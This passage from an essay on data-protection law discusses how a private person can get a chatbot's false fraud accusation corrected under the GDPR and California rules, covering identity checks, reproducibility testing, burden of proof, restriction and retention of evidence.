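Pavur and Knerr suggest that a government service could check people's documents and give companies a simple yes or no. The EU's digital identity wallets, which member states are due to offer by the end of 2026, should allow something similar by letting people share single details. Neither would show which Anna Berg the chatbot was describing. A lawyer or a teachers' union could confirm both her identity and that she is the person described in a short letter: "We have verified our client's identity, and she is the Anna Berg who taught at this school until 2019." She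 would show her documents once, to someone she chose, however many chatbots she complained about. The drawbacks are the cost and that one more office knows about the accusation. The company also has to check that the lawyer is real, but it can do that in a public register.

### Finding the error in the model

A saved conversation can reveal more than the error. If Anna Berg typed "Why does it say fraud when I had cancer?", a screenshot of that conversation contains her diagnosis. She would do better to open a new conversation, ask what an employer would ask, and send only that exchange.

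The company may not get the same answer, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. *Who Gets Named* (2026) examined how often search-based chatbots name individuals when they answer questions about a city and a category of business. Where an answer had named someone, repeating the prompt brought the name up again in a median of only 5% of attempts. At that rate, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

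1 − 0.95ⁿ

One clean answer doesn't show that the error has gone, because the company would need 14 attempts for an even chance of reproducing it and 59 for a 95% chance. Questions that contain Anna Berg's name should give steadier results, but "Which local teachers have committed fraud?" may give results much like those in that study.

Searching the training data can't replace these tests. Graßhoff and colleagues conclude that the company has to examine the model itself, case by case, so staff have to type her name and the accusation into it repeatedly, and each test leaves a log. The question about local teachers may also produce allegations against other people, who haven't complained and don't know about the test. *Who Gets Named* leaves its chatbots' answers unpublished because they contain other people's personal data.

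### The Article 11 argument

Graßhoff and colleagues doubt that the law can require much of this probing. They read Article 11 of the GDPR as prohibiting a company from obtaining or processing extra information solely to identify someone, and think privacy audits may be an example. They worry that upholding one person's rights could compromise other people's privacy, especially where a company doesn't have the training data and can only attack the model from outside.

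The concern is sound, but Article 11 of the GDPR is weaker than they suggest. It applies when a company's purposes don't require it to identify the person. The company is then not obliged to process additional information just to comply with the GDPR, but the Article doesn't forbid it from doing so. The company also loses its right to refuse if the person supplies information that makes identification possible, as Anna Berg does when she gives her name, her school and the question that produced the false answer. Article 11 is a reasonable defence for declining to search the model for everything it might associate with her, but a weak one for refusing to enter the question she sent.

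### Tools that start from a name

The most established audits can't help a person reporting an error. Engineers must insert random invented facts, known as canaries, into the data before training, then test whether the model reveals them. The test measures only the model's general tendency to leak training data. Graßhoff and colleagues add that many methods for detecting memorized data are unreliable and depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

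Newer tools start with a person. Staufer's *What Should LLMs Forget?* compares the probability a model gives to a true fact about someone with the probabilities of false alternatives, using several wordings. In tests of 200 people and 15 models, the associations were stronger in larger models and for people with a larger web presence. But the test requires the true fact, which Anna Berg wants to keep to herself.

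She can test the false claim instead. Suppose a model gives "a fraud conviction" a probability of 0.30 as the reason she left, but an average of 0.05 for twenty invented teachers. The claim is six times as probable with her name, so the model has tied it to her in particular. If the figure is about 0.30 for all of them, the model predicts fraud whenever a teacher leaves suddenly, and a rule for all private people would fix more than a correction for one. The test doesn't require anyone to know about her illness.

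With an open-weight model, she or someone helping her can run the test on their own computer without telling anyone. A hosted model is less private because each question goes to the company. Even the tool Staufer and Morehouse built for people to check their own names has to send the name to OpenAI when it queries GPT-4o. Many hosted services also don't show probabilities, so the tester has to repeat the question and count the answers.

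### How much proof a company may demand

In *TU and RE v Google*, two managers of a group of investment companies asked Google to delist articles that they said were inaccurate. Google refused because it didn't know whether the articles were accurate, according to Axios' *Google must remove inaccurate search data if asked, EU court rules* (2022). The Court of Justice ruled that the managers had to prove the information was manifestly inaccurate, but had to provide only the evidence they could reasonably be expected to find. They didn't need a judgment against the publisher, according to the court's press release, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022).

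The court applied a similar standard to Article 16 in *Deldits*, a Hungarian case from March 2025. VP, an Iranian refugee, had obtained asylum in 2014 with medical certificates stating that his gender identity was male, but the asylum register listed him as female. When he asked for a correction in 2022, the authority refused because he hadn't proved that he'd had surgery. The court ruled that an authority may require "relevant and sufficient evidence" that it can reasonably expect the person to provide, as FRA's *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025) records. It may never require proof of surgery, because that requirement would undermine the rights to physical integrity and private life.

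The ruling limits intrusive demands but does not end them. CJEU's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025) explains that a medical certificate, including a psychiatric diagnosis, may be suitable evidence. VP had already given the authorities such certificates, but someone else in that position might have to disclose a diagnosis to correct one letter in a register.

Anna Berg's case is easier because the disputed fact is a conviction. If she has none, the chatbot's sentence is false whatever her real reason for leaving, so a hospital letter isn't relevant. A criminal-record certificate would settle it, though it may also show her address and any other offence, such as an old driving conviction. The lawyer who confirms her identity could check the certificate and report only that it lists no fraud conviction.

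Even that may be more than a chatbot company should ask for, because its own system generated the statement, whereas Google was linking to other people's articles. Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes a controller responsible for showing that it complies with the accuracy principle. If the company can't point to any source for the conviction, she has nothing to rebut, and the company ought to accept her word. If it finds a report of a charge, it can reasonably ask for the prosecutors' notice that they dropped it.

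Some claims can't be proven false without revealing the truth. If a chatbot wrongly says that a man doesn't have a particular infection, he can't prove the error without revealing that he does. But a company needs proof only if its response depends on whether the claim is true. If it is willing to stop its chatbot from discussing a private person's health either way, it has no reason to ask for proof.

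### California's rules on corrections

California gives residents the right to have larger businesses correct information about them, and its regulations cover evidence in more detail than the GDPR does. A business has to consider all the circumstances and may refuse a correction if the information is more likely than not accurate. It may demand documents from the person only if they are needed to rebut its own documents. If the business wasn't the source of the information and has nothing to support it, the person's assertion may be enough.

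That last rule is hard to apply to an invented conviction, because the company's own model is the source. But the reasoning behind it still applies, since the company has no document that contradicts her. The law also excludes publicly available information, so it may not cover a dispute over a published news report.

A business may delete the disputed information instead of correcting it if the deletion doesn't harm the person or if the person agrees to it. The regulations treat lost chances of a job, housing or credit as harm. This addresses the dispute over blocking more clearly than the GDPR does. If Anna Berg lived in California, the company could remove the fraud claim. Someone in Martin Bernklau's position could argue that blocking his whole name would lose him work, and that the company therefore needed his consent.

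In California, a business may use documents a person submits with a correction request only to correct the information and to keep the records the law requires, and it must protect them with reasonable security.

### Stopping the answer while the company checks

Under the GDPR, a company normally has a month to respond and can add two more for complex or numerous requests. A false conviction could therefore stay in the chatbot's answers for three months while she and the company argue about certificates. The longer it stays, the more pressure she is under to send everything she has, including the hospital letter.

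A restriction under Article 18 can relieve that pressure, because she can ask for one just by contesting the statement. On the day her request arrives, the company could stop the chatbot from discussing her departure, and decide later whether it needs any proof. It has to tell her before it lifts the restriction, which gives her time to send more information.

Anyone could abuse an immediate restriction to suppress an accurate statement for a few weeks. The company can limit this by restricting only the disputed statement rather than everything about the person, and by reviewing requests about public figures first. Outsiders can also notice the restriction, as they can any refusal that applies to only one person. For a private person accused of a crime, these drawbacks seem small compared with leaving the accusation up.

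### The file that remains

After the company decides on her request, it still has whatever she sent. It has some legitimate reasons to keep a record, since she may complain to a regulator, the error may return in the next model, and the company may have to show that it acted. California requires businesses to keep records of requests and how they responded for at least 24 months.

The company doesn't need to keep the evidence itself for any of this. It can write "certificate seen on 4 March, no fraud conviction" and destroy its copy. California's regulations already take a similar approach to identity checks, requiring a business to delete new data it collected for verification as soon as practical after handling the request, except for records it must keep. Keeping only the note weakens the company's position if someone later accuses it of accepting a forged certificate, so it may want to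 hold on to the copy until the time for a challenge has passed. A lawyer's letter avoids this problem because the company can keep it without holding anything about her health or her other records.

The company should also keep the note separate from the list of corrections that the chatbot uses, so that no question can make the chatbot reveal it. To protect the note from impostors, the company could give her a long random code when she first writes and require it for any later request about the file. She would not need an account or have to provide any more personal data. If she loses the code, the company can rely on the lawyer who vouched for her.

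Finally, the company has to keep request files out of its training data. A complaint typically quotes the accusation and denies it at length, and the experiments on negation suggest that a model could learn the accusation from it. If Anna Berg's complaint includes the hospital letter, the model may learn the diagnosis as well. California's limit on reuse would rule out training on the documents she supplied, and the GDPR would require the company to justify using them for such a different purpose. A rule that covers only the complaints database may still miss a complaint she first made to the chatbot, because that message is stored among ordinary conversations, which some services reuse for training.
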